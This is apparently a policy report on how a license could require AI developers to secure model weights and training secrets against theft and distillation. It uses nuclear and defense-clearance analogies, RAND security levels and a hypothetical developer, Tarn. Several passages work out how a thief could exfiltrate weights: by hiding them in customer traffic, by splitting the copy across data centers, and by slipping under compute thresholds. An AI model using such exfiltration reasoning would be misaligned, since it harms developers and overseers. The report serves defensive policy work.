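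| Category | Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more | Plutonium or uranium-233 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 5,000 grams or more | 2,000 grams or more |
| II | Over 1,000 grams, but less than Category I | Over 500 grams, but less than Category I |
| III | Over 15 grams, up to 1,000 | Over 15 grams, up to 500 |

Many plants hold a mixture, so the rules use a weighted total. A plant adds its grams of uranium-235 to 2.5 times its combined grams of plutonium and uranium-233. If the total is 5,000 or more, the plant has a "formula quantity" and belongs in Category I.

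Suppose a plant has 2,000 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1,300 grams of plutonium. Its total is 2,000 + (2.5 × 1,300) = 5,250, so the plant is in Category I. If the plant shipped out 200 grams of plutonium, its total would fall to 4,750 and it would drop to Category II.

A Category I plant needs much more protection than a Category III site. It must have armed guards, layers of barriers, and searches of people leaving the areas that hold the material. A Category III site mainly needs a controlled area, a way to detect intruders, and someone to respond.

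A Category I plant must also be able to defeat a specified type of attack, called the design basis threat. For theft, the plant must assume that the attackers are well trained and willing to kill or die. They may come in several groups through different entrances and may have help from an insider. They can carry automatic weapons and explosives, use vehicles and mount a cyberattack. The public rule omits details such as the number of attackers, which the commission shares only with people who need them.

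Before it gets the material, an applicant must describe how it will meet these requirements. To hold a formula quantity, it submits a physical security plan and a plan for controlling and accounting for the material, and the commission reviews both as part of the license application. Nuclear power plants, which have their own rules, must put their security program in place before fuel enters the protected area. The license also limits how much material a company may hold and in what form. A company licensed only for low-enriched fuel would need the commission's permission to bring in bomb-grade uranium.

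### Ownership, copying and constant use

The facility clearance is a poor model for regulating something a company owns. It protects information that the government has classified, and the government can generally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. Tarn trained its model with its own money, so a facility clearance would not cover the weights. The weights are also not "controlled unclassified information", a less restrictive category, because the definition on eCFR excludes information that a company keeps on its own systems and that did not come from the government or from work for it.

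If the government revoked Tarn's clearance, Tarn would return the Navy's data and lose the Navy's business, but its weights would stay on the research cluster with the same weak security. A developer that didn't want classified work wouldn't need a clearance at all.

The nuclear system handles ownership much better. Until 1964 the federal government owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium in American industry. Congress then let companies own these materials, but they still needed a license to possess them. Congress could do the same for the weights of dangerous models. Tarn would own its model's weights, as a fuel company owns its uranium, but would need a license to possess them.

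Nuclear material accounting detects theft by finding that material is missing, so the method does not work for model weights, which can be copied while the original stays in place. A plant adds what it receives to its starting inventory, subtracts what it ships, and compares the result with what it measures. Category I plants do a full physical inventory at least every six months and monitor their processes in between. For the most attractive material, their tests must have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the sudden loss of five kilograms, as calculated by the regulatory formula, within three working days.

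These methods work because a thief who takes plutonium leaves less of it behind. If a thief copied one of Tarn's 40 checkpoints, Tarn would still have all 40 intact, so even an hourly count would not reveal the theft. Recovery is also less useful, because if the police found the stolen copy, Tarn could not be sure that the thief had not made another.

Defense contractors also have to guard against copying, since a spy can photograph a document and put it back. The clearance system therefore limits who can see a document and keeps classified computers apart from ordinary ones. It is a better guide than the nuclear rules to protecting weights from copying, but security violations still occur. GAO reports that 815 were open at some point in fiscal 2025, most of them involving classified information that ended up on an unclassified system.

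Tarn could count movements of data instead of checkpoints, and raise an alarm if too much data left the building. But the model has to answer customers over the internet all day. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and Tarn sends out 100 million answers a day, each about 750 words long, or about 5 kilobytes. Tarn's ordinary traffic is then half a terabyte a day, so every four days it sends out as much data as the weights contain. A thief who hid pieces of the weights among the answers would be much harder to catch than one carrying plutonium past a radiation detector.

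A nuclear power plant also earns its money from material in constant use, but its fuel stays in a reactor at one site and leaves by truck, separately from the electricity it sells. Tarn might run its model in a dozen data centers, where stolen weights could leave over the same network that carries answers to customers. Isolating that network completely would protect the weights but cut off the customers.

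For years, only two commercial plants, in Tennessee and Virginia, have been licensed to hold Category I quantities. Both mainly make reactor fuel for the Navy. They don't serve the public over a network, and their main customer is the government that wants the security. Tarn would have to recover the cost of security from customers who could switch to a cheaper rival. The nuclear precedent therefore shows that a private company can meet very strict security requirements, but it provides little evidence about whether one could do so in a competitive consumer market.

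Belfield finds the nuclear analogy appealing for a different reason. Frontier training needs large, expensive data centers and chips from very few suppliers. He counts 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each type of equipment under nuclear export controls, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. He expects regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. He is probably right that a government could find and inspect these companies. But running a stolen copy takes far less computing power than training did, so the chip supply chain helps much less in finding a thief.

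### What an AI license could borrow

Graded security requirements should transfer, though an AI license would have to grade a model by what it can do rather than by quantity. Twice as much plutonium can make more bombs, but a second copy of Tarn's model gives a thief no new abilities. Abilities are much harder to measure than grams of plutonium. The operator of a uranium plant also chooses how far to enrich its material, whereas Tarn may discover a dangerous ability halfway through training, so its security should stay one category above what the model's known abilities require.

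The license should also define the attacker a developer must be able to stop, because "adequate" security could mean almost anything. An inspector can then assess whether Tarn would stop ten experienced criminals with $1 million, as RAND's SL3 is meant to do. The regulator could publish a general description of the attacker and give developers the secret details, as the NRC does with nuclear licensees.

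A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, does not require nuclear power plants to protect themselves against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because national defense is left to the US government. An AI license that required SL4 or SL5 would instead make private companies responsible for stopping foreign governments, which are among the attackers most likely to steal weights. Foreign governments also spy on defense contractors, but the US government helps those contractors and pays them for the work. An AI regulator should probably offer similar support before it holds Tarn to SL4.

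Prior approval should transfer too. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would need another to train a model in one of them. The regulator could then inspect a data center before it held any valuable weights. Smith suggests the Energy Department as a possible licensing body, partly because it has experience with supercomputers and nuclear weapon secrets.

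Defense contractors have begun to try the kind of shared site that smaller AI developers could rent. According to NISPPAC, a pilot program in the 2025 defense authorization act lets small firms and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's systems without building their own cleared facilities.

The easiest rule to transfer is the one that makes named people responsible. Tarn's senior official would have to sign a statement each year that the company had inspected its security and corrected the problems. An official who knew that any of three hundred people could copy a checkpoint alone would have a strong personal reason to fix this before signing, especially if a false statement carried a penalty. The insider-threat official would also need authority over the research cluster, because that person's job under the clearance rules is to protect classified information, which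 would not include Tarn's weights.

The clearance system's rule on revocation is also useful. A contractor that loses its clearance must return or dispose of classified material, and a developer that loses its license could similarly be required to move its weights to an approved site or delete them.

### The contract route in the 2026 defense act

Congress has already chosen a narrower approach for AI that the Pentagon buys. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, directs the secretary of defense to develop a security framework for these systems and write it into the department's contracting rules. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) explicitly covers model weights, along with source code, training data and details of the methods used to build the system. Ferraro of the law firm Crowell & Moring calls the provision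 "an important first" in *CMMC for AI*.

The framework must scale security to the national security or foreign policy risk if someone stole an AI system or tampered with it. The most capable systems get priority, and the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. The department must build on its existing cybersecurity rules for contractors where it can, and weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI development.

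Section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing the framework or changing the contracting rules. The department only had to send the congressional defense committees a status update within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The law does not require it to publish that update, so outsiders may not know how far the work has progressed. Until the department changes its contracting rules or takes similar action, section 1513 does not itself require contractors to do anything.

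Suppose the rules are finished and Tarn sells a model to the Pentagon. Tarn would have to protect that model's weights, and it could lose the contract if it didn't. This is more than California requires, since a frank description of weak security would not be enough. But the defense law covers only systems that the Pentagon acquires and their components. Tarn could argue that a checkpoint of its next model, possibly the most valuable thing on the research cluster, is not covered because the Pentagon has not bought it yet.

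The law's wording on insider threats is also narrow. It requires the framework to address risks from the Defense Department's workforce but does not explicitly mention contractors' employees. The department could still cover them, since the framework must address theft of AI systems. If the department left them out, the rules might do little to reduce the risk from the three hundred people who can copy Tarn's weights.

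The biggest weakness is that Tarn can refuse the contract. Pentagon business would have to earn Tarn at least $160 million a year in profit to cover the net cost of better controls in the earlier example, and a company with $6 billion in revenue might decide to do without it. Anthropic, a frontier developer, has already refused the military's terms.

A contract rule could still help before Congress passes a licensing law. The department could use it to test which security controls developers can meet, and a licensing agency could later adopt the ones that worked. The agency would need that experience most when licensing developers that had never sold to the government, because nobody would yet have checked their security.

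## Which assets a license would have to protect

The 2026 defense act protects more than model weights. A licensing law would need its own list of assets, with definitions clear enough for an inspector to apply. If the list were too short, Tarn Labs could follow every rule and still have something nearly as useful as the weights stolen, but a list that was too long would cover most of what Tarn's researchers write and say to each other.

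### What a thief could take

Suppose Tarn has trained a model with 1 trillion weights, which fill a 2-terabyte file at two bytes each. Tarn also has earlier and altered versions of the model, the knowledge that went into making it, and the passwords and keys that protect all of these.

| Asset | What a thief gains | Where Tarn keeps it | Who needs it | Can a rule identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
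| Final weights | The finished model, ready to run or alter | Servers that answer customers, and backups | The serving software and a few engineers | Easily, since Tarn knows which file it runs |
| Checkpoints | A model close to the final one, or one the thief can finish training | Research cluster | Researchers who run tests and experiments | Yes, if it names partly trained models |
| Fine-tunes | The same general abilities, often stronger at one job | Research cluster and product teams' servers | Product teams, sometimes a customer's engineers | Yes, from records of how Tarn made them |
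| Compressed copies | Nearly the same model in a smaller file that costs less to run | Serving machines, sometimes at a customer's site | Engineers who cut running costs | From records, but not by comparing files |
| Distilled models | Some of the abilities, in a much smaller model | Wherever Tarn offers a cheap model, perhaps on phones | Product teams and customers | With difficulty, since the new weights are unrelated numbers |
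| Algorithmic secrets | The ability to build better models, given enough computers | Code, documents, chat messages and people's heads | Most researchers, for some part of them | Only if Tarn labels them |
| Credentials and keys | Whatever they open | Key stores, laptops, configuration files | Everyone who logs in, and much of the software | Yes, by what they open |

Engineers usually compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which they call quantization. At half a byte per weight, Tarn's file shrinks from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes, and the model may behave much as before. But the file's contents change completely, so a digital fingerprint of the original would not match the copy. A rule therefore has to cover compressed copies based on how Tarn made them, not on what the files contain.

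An encryption key can be only 32 bytes long, yet a thief who has it and an encrypted copy of the weights can decrypt them. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials. A license could require Tarn to guard each key as strictly as the most valuable asset it unlocks.

### How the legal texts define weights

The most detailed definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Trump administration abandoned before companies had to comply. Its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Exporting those weights to any country would have required a license, with some exceptions. The rule defined a weight as any value that a model learns in training.

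The rule also explained how to count operations. In a simple network, training on one piece of data takes about six operations per weight: two to produce an output and four to work out how to correct it. Training a model with N weights on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6ND operations. If Tarn trained its model on 20 trillion tokens, the total would be about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26, which is just over the threshold. Later fine-tuning adds to the total.

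This method leaves out most of Tarn's checkpoints. Suppose Tarn saves 40 at equal intervals, one every 3 × 10^24 operations. Training up to the 33rd takes 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. Someone who stole that checkpoint could finish the training with another 2.1 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of what Tarn used for the full run. A license should cover every checkpoint from a run that the developer expects to cross the threshold.

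ECCN 4E091 did not cover published weights. The National Law Review explains that published software and technology fall outside the export regulations altogether.

The exclusion extended to closed models built on published ones, unless the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent of a benchmark figure, which the National Law Review takes to be the number of operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. Suppose Tarn downloads an open model and uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train it to break into computer networks. ECCN 4E091 would not have controlled the resulting weights, even if Tarn kept them secret, and the model could be more dangerous than anything Tarn has built itself.

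A further exclusion would have depended on the best open model. The government would have estimated how many operations it takes to match that model using the most efficient published methods, and any model trained with fewer would have been exempt. The threshold would have risen as open models improved. If the estimate had been 3 × 10^26, Tarn's 1.2 × 10^26 model would have been exempt. Presumably the rule excluded such models because there is little point in guarding what anyone can download. But the exclusion compared computing power rather than ability, so Tarn's model would have been exempt even if secret methods had made it much better than the open one with less than half the computing.

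The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to explain how they secure "nonpublic model weights". It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts fine-tuning toward it, so it has the same problem with checkpoints. The bill covers only models "made available or used" in commerce, and Tarn's lawyers could argue that a model still in training is neither. The duty also falls on large developers, not on whoever holds the weights. If Tarn let a small hospital chain run a fine-tuned model on the chain's own servers, this clause would not require the chain to protect the weights.

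California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure "unreleased" weights. That word is ambiguous for Tarn, which has released its model to customers but not the weight file. The sensible reading is that the file remains unreleased, but a legislature could avoid the argument by using the federal bill's word, "nonpublic". The clause covers only weights, so Tarn would not have to describe how it protects its training code.

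The EU's rules cover more, because the AI Act's duty extends to the model's physical infrastructure. The code of practice's register of storage locations would also have to include a forgotten checkpoint on an old server. A training method that exists only in a researcher's memory is harder to fit under a duty to protect a model and its infrastructure.

### Algorithmic secrets

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was controlling weights rather than code because model architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the unpublished part still matters a great deal. They call it "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and know-how that make AI systems noticeably better or cheaper. These include ways to design and train a model, improve it after the main training run, and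 run it efficiently.

Research on language models from 2012 to 2023 found that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate continued, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.5 × 10^25 in two years. A thief would rarely gain the whole eightfold saving by stealing Tarn's methods, because other companies publish or rediscover much of the same progress.

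Stolen secrets are also useless to many thieves. A criminal gang that stole Tarn's weights could run the model that same week, but to use its training recipe the gang would need a data center, training data and skilled engineers. A rival company or a government may have all of these, and can use the recipe for every later model. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole the idea before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained afterward more useful.

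RAND also points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks despite reportedly using about a tenth of the computing. The cost savings are easy to exaggerate, because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of one model, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Still, the case is evidence that clever methods can partly make up for scarce chips, which is why a government might want to steal such methods, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek stole any.

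Tarn can keep its weights on a few servers and forbid copies elsewhere, but it cannot confine its methods this way, because the same training technique may exist in code on an engineer's laptop, in a planning document and in the memories of twenty people. Some valuable ideas are also short enough to pass on in conversation. RAND's experts said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

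RAND counts 44 ways to steal insights, including six that it did not list for weights, such as getting former employees to talk, drawing secrets out of current ones, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts were most worried about human sources, including staff who accidentally give something away at a conference. An AI coding assistant that has read all of Tarn's code can also leak secrets inside the company by answering questions from people who are not supposed to see some of it.

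The report sets out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for the same five categories of attacker as SL1 to SL5. Each ISL adds to the ones below it and to the weight protections at the matching SL.

| Level | Main measures that RAND adds for insights | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests; software that detects intruders on important devices | Very little |
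| ISL2 | Sharing of sensitive research only within teams that need it; encrypted disks and messages; exit procedures for departing staff; protection for whistleblowers | Small |
| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels on documents; formal compartments, each with a list of authorized people; screening of new hires and monitoring for unusual behavior; no personal devices or removable drives | Noticeable limits on collaboration |
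| ISL4 | Encryption that separates compartments; two people present for access to the most sensitive insights; isolated networks; soundproof and radio-shielded rooms; reviews of publications; rules on foreign travel and reporting of relationships | A different way of running the company |
| ISL5 | No one works in more than one of the top compartments; government-style vetting; no remote work; separate suppliers for different compartments; living quarters on site | Security comes before keeping systems running |

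Compartments are the main defense at every level from ISL2 up. If Tarn splits its training recipe among five teams, a spy on one team learns a fifth of it. But research often advances when someone combines ideas from different teams, so strict compartments slow it down. The experts mostly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. At the higher levels, some with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that shielded rooms were worth the money, while most with intelligence backgrounds thought the rooms were essential against governments.

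RAND wrote the levels for developers to use, not as regulations, and took no position on which insights deserve protection. If an agency required ISL4 for every secret, it would interfere with the travel and friendships of hundreds of employees to protect ideas that a rival might publish the next month.

A license could reasonably require ISL2 for all unpublished research and ISL3 for methods that the developer itself labels most sensitive. Tarn might label too little to save trouble, but it also has a commercial reason to protect its best ideas. An inspector could check whether labeled documents were stored where they should be. Tarn would remain free to publish any method it chose, which would avoid most of the First Amendment problem with secrecy orders. Its weights might still need SL4, since RAND accepts that a company can reasonably protect weights and insights at different levels.

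### Distillation through a public service

A company can get some of Tarn's abilities by distillation, without stealing a file. The company opens accounts, asks Tarn millions of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Tarn's terms of service would prohibit a competitor from distilling Tarn.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, the use of software tools, and step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new model within 24 hours of the model's release.

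Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

In June, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had run a larger campaign (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* reports 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a September news report, describes a single Alibaba operation with 151 million exchanges.

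These accusations come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it names and supports export controls that the findings would help justify. It says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. The method is plausible, but outsiders cannot check the results without the underlying records.

The June figures show why such campaigns are hard to spot. Spread over 45 days and 25,000 accounts, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 26 a day per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed. The same campaign against Tarn, which answers 100 million questions a day, would make up 0.64 percent of its traffic. To detect it, Tarn would have to notice that thousands of accounts were asking similar questions about the same few skills.

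Even perfect weight security would not prevent distillation while Tarn sold access to the model, because the distillers collect only answers that Tarn sends them.

Companies can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, watching for coordinated accounts and sharing warnings with each other. Anthropic says it is doing all three. Companies can also hide the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, because a model trained on that reasoning learns more than one trained on the answer alone. But this protection can fail. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that, according to the security firm Xint, a flaw at OpenAI let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

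A license could include a duty to look for distillation, but it should be separate from the duty to guard the weights. An inspector can check whether three hundred people are able to copy a checkpoint and require Tarn to fix it, but could not certify that none of Tarn's customers was training a rival model on its outputs. The agency could fairly penalize Tarn for ignoring thousands of linked accounts, though not simply because a distillation campaign had succeeded.

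Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. If the developer of a distilled model publishes its weights, as Moonshot does with its Kimi models, anyone can download the model, along with any dangerous abilities it picked up from the original.

### Three tests for a model's descendants

Suppose Tarn's license requires SL4 for its 1.2 × 10^26 model because the model can break into well-defended networks. Tarn then makes four more models from it:

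- It fine-tunes the model to find flaws in software, using another 10^24 operations.
- It compresses the fine-tune to a quarter of its size, and tests show almost no loss of ability.
- It trains a small student, with 20 billion weights, on 2 trillion tokens of the fine-tune's answers about computer security. The student is surprisingly good at hacking.
- It trains another student of the same size on the fine-tune's answers to customer-service questions. This one can explain a phone bill but cannot hack anything.

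Eight months later, a rival uses better methods to match Tarn's original model with half the computing, and without using anything of Tarn's.

Congress could use any of three tests to decide whether these models need protection. A compute test covers any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A lineage test covers any model made from a covered model's weights or trained on its answers. A capability test covers any model that can do something dangerous.

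| Model | Compute test | Lineage test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Yes (1.21 × 10^26) | Yes | Yes |
| Compressed copy | Yes, if it keeps the original's count | Yes | Yes |
| Security student | No (2.4 × 10^23) | Yes | Yes |
| Customer-service student | No (2.4 × 10^23) | Yes | No |
| Rival's model | No (6 × 10^25) | No | Yes |

The compute test misses both the security student and the rival's model. The FRONTIER Act would have this weakness because it counts the operations used to train or modify a model but not those used to train the teacher model. One provision of the bill lets a Commerce Department official raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even though more of the dangerous models will fall below the threshold as training methods improve.

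ECCN 4E091 dealt with students more cleverly. If more than 10 percent of a model's training used unpublished data from a single teacher, the model's compute count included the operations that produced the data. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the count included the teacher's own training. Producing 2 trillion tokens with Tarn's fine-tune takes about 4 × 10^24 operations. Adding the fine-tune's 1.21 × 10^26 and the student's 2.4 × 10^23 gives about 1.25 × 10^26, so the rule would have covered both students. Its compute test took account of a model's lineage but did not distinguish the harmless student from the dangerous one.

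The rule would also have been easy to avoid. A student model that took 11 percent of its training from Tarn's answers would have counted as more than 10^26 operations, but one that took 9 percent would have counted as 2.4 × 10^23. Because the rule ignored published data, someone could have posted Tarn's answers online as a free dataset, and Tarn's model would no longer have counted as a teacher of the students trained on them.

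The lineage test catches everything Tarn made, but it depends on Tarn's records, since nobody can reliably identify a student's teacher from the student's weights. It also covers too much. If Tarn trained a third student on the customer-service student's answers, that model and every later generation would also need SL4, so Tarn could never put even a simple billing assistant descended from these models on a customer's phone.

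The capability test gives the right answer in all five rows only because the example assumes the tests are accurate. In practice, Tarn would have to test every fine-tune and student thoroughly. A company that makes hundreds of small fine-tunes a year would struggle to test them all this way before securing any of them.

Combining the three would be better. Every descendant would start at the security level of the model it came from, and Tarn could apply this rule on the first day without testing anything. Tarn could then lower the level for a model by showing that it stayed harmless after a determined attacker trained it further. The customer-service student would probably pass and could go on phones. The security student would fail and stay behind SL4 controls, even though it is small enough to run on a laptop.

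The agency would still use a compute threshold to decide which unrelated models to test. A threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the federal bill's figure, would cover the rival's model but not a small student model that a foreign company had trained on answers it got from Tarn through fake accounts. That company would also have no reason to apply for an American license.

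## Whether developers can keep out state attackers, and at what cost

Tarn's license would require SL4 for its best hacking model and, at first, for everything Tarn makes from it. As far as outsiders can tell, no AI company has fully reached SL4. The leading American developers seem close to SL3, which RAND designed to stop criminals and insiders but not foreign intelligence services.

### Where developers stand

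On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that two people familiar with the matter placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, though Daily Sabah says Reuters could not verify the report. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as telling the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said that even SL3 would be well below what it takes to stop a state like China. These ratings estimate how well the companies could resist an attack. A Greek account of the story, newmoney's *Financial Times*, points out that they are not evidence that anyone has stolen weights.

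Neither company's response contradicts the rating. Anthropic said it needs to invest more to deal with advanced state attackers. OpenAI said it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains a similar admission. According to a security blogger's analysis, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown software flaws in one attack. This fits a rating just below SL3, because SL3 covers insiders. Anthropic also wrote that no frontier developer can currently stop these attackers.

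Anthropic listed ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, and limits on how fast data can leave. It redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six, so a reader can't tell whether the two-person rule has exceptions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that a trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's report but did not. The report is therefore a self-assessment. It is fairly credible about Anthropic's own weaknesses, which the company had little reason to invent. It is less credible about other developers, because Anthropic cannot inspect them and benefits if readers believe that nobody does better.

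A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the software that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The test shows that outsiders can find problems a company missed, but it does not measure how hard the model weights are to steal.

Companies' written commitments are even weaker evidence of their actual security. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. These scores cover every part of managing severe risks, not just security. The researchers also found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them, and qualified major decisions with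 phrases like "as appropriate". An inspector would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, provides for regular risk reports and external review.

The reported ratings cover only Anthropic and OpenAI, so there is less public evidence about Google DeepMind. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry group working on SL5, said in her talk *Security* that most people regard Google as a leader in security. Yet a Google engineer had taken more than 500 documents about chip design.

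Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. In September 2024, Belfield thought that nobody met SL3. If these estimates are comparable, the leaders have advanced by about one level in two years. That pace is a poor basis for expecting SL4 in another two years, because each estimate was an informal judgment and RAND expects the effort to rise steeply with each level.

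Anthropic expects protecting weights to get harder for three reasons: it is adding computers from suppliers whose security varies, AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenses are maturing, and better customer checks make theft relatively more attractive to people who can't get access legitimately. A company that keeps all its current controls could therefore still become more vulnerable to theft.

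### What SL4 and SL5 would add

RAND's experts (2024) estimated that the most capable states have a better than 80 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, compared with less than 20 percent for amateurs. At SL4, RAND therefore assumes that attackers will get past some of the software and relies on hardware for the most important protections. Relying on hardware in this way would change how Tarn builds its data centers.

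Tarn would first have to isolate the weights. At SL4 it would keep them on a separate store and send all traffic through a few exits, each with specialized hardware that an engineer can inspect thoroughly. At SL5 the store would have no connection to the outside world. Only the copies used to serve customers could stay connected, and they would need their own strict protections.

A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls that computer could copy them from its memory even if they are encrypted on disk. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the chip. Before Tarn's key server releases the decryption key, the chip has to prove that it is running approved software. An administrator, or a thief with an administrator's password, would see only encrypted data. A flaw in the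 chip or the approved software could still expose the weights.

For SL5, RAND recommends developing a more specialized device, modeled on the tamper-resistant boxes that banks use to protect encryption keys. Those boxes can use a key without revealing it. The version for AI models would hold the weights, accept a question and return only an answer. Engineers would have to make it fast enough to serve millions of people.

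Tarn would also need to trust the companies that supply its equipment. At SL4 it would audit the code in its hardware and let its computers run only approved programs. At SL5 it would have to make its hardware and software itself or buy them from an extremely reliable source. Thiergart says there is no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so developers need other controls to make up for parts they cannot fully trust.

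SL4 also requires much stricter physical protection, with more guards, a detailed record of everyone who enters, a ban on personal devices near the weights, and shielding against spies who pick up signals from the equipment. At SL5, staff also disable most communications hardware. If the system that serves customers fails, an engineer is not allowed to plug in an outside laptop to find the fault, so customers might wait longer for a repair.

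In 2024 RAND listed seven measures that a company could put in place within a year, including storing all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and using confidential computing. None was in wide use at the time. RAND thought parts of SL5, such as redesigning data centers, tightly limiting access to the weights and adding many backup defenses, might take years. It left out measures that depended on new scientific research, so the main obstacles are engineering, money and time.

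The evidence since then shows plans and prototypes more than finished systems. Thiergart's SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, wanted to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years, by about May 2028. She said in the same talk that nobody knew whether a company could keep serving customers at SL5. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, reports that the task force has since been working on prototypes and a standard that companies could adopt.

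*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., July 2026) ranks security measures by importance, based on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. The experts put a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI first, so they seem to have thought that technical defenses alone would not be enough. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-resistant module for weights eighth. RAND had recommended both two years earlier, which suggests that a lot of work remains.

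Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI companies. They disclose that Irregular could profit from recommendations such as more red-teaming (hiring experts to attack a system), more auditing and wider security standards. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias, but a regulator should still get a second opinion before requiring services that Irregular sells.

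### Limiting how fast data can leave

A limit on outgoing data is one of the few SL4 measures whose effect is easy to calculate. Suppose Tarn stores its model's 1 trillion weights at one byte each, which makes a 1-terabyte file. A connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so a thief could send the file out in about 13 minutes. If Tarn limited the connection to 1 megabyte a second, the theft would take about 11.6 days.

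The delay gives Tarn time to notice the leak. If its security team had a 20 percent chance each day of spotting it, the team would catch the thief before the copy was complete about 92 percent of the time. If the copy took 13 minutes, the chance would be about 0.2 percent. The limit has to be built into hardware, because an intruder with an administrator's password could switch off a software limit.

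A thief could cut the time to 5.8 days by first compressing the weights to half a byte each. The small hacking model that Tarn trained on its larger model's answers has only 20 billion weights, so stealing it would take less than six hours even at one byte each. Tarn would need to set a tighter limit for small models or store them where even a slow connection can't reach them.

Serving customers makes the limit harder to set. Tarn sends out about half a terabyte of answers a day, or 5.8 megabytes a second on average, so a single connection limited to 1 megabyte a second could carry only about a sixth of them. Suppose Tarn spreads its customers evenly over a dozen data centers, each with its own limit of 1 megabyte a second. Their combined capacity would be about twice the average traffic. A thief using only the spare capacity at one data center would need about 22 days to take the file, but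 a thief inside all twelve could take a different twelfth from each and finish in less than two days. Tarn would have to watch the total as well as each connection, and it would need higher limits if its customers wanted images or video.

How much security hampers research depends on where the work happens. Researchers who stay inside the protected cluster could run large experiments at full speed, taking out only test scores and charts. But moving one checkpoint to another site would take 11.6 days, and moving all 40 would take about 15 months. Tarn also couldn't train one model across two data centers, because the centers would have to exchange huge amounts of data throughout the run. A fast private line between the two sites would solve both problems, but a thief could then steal the weights through whichever site had the less secure exit.

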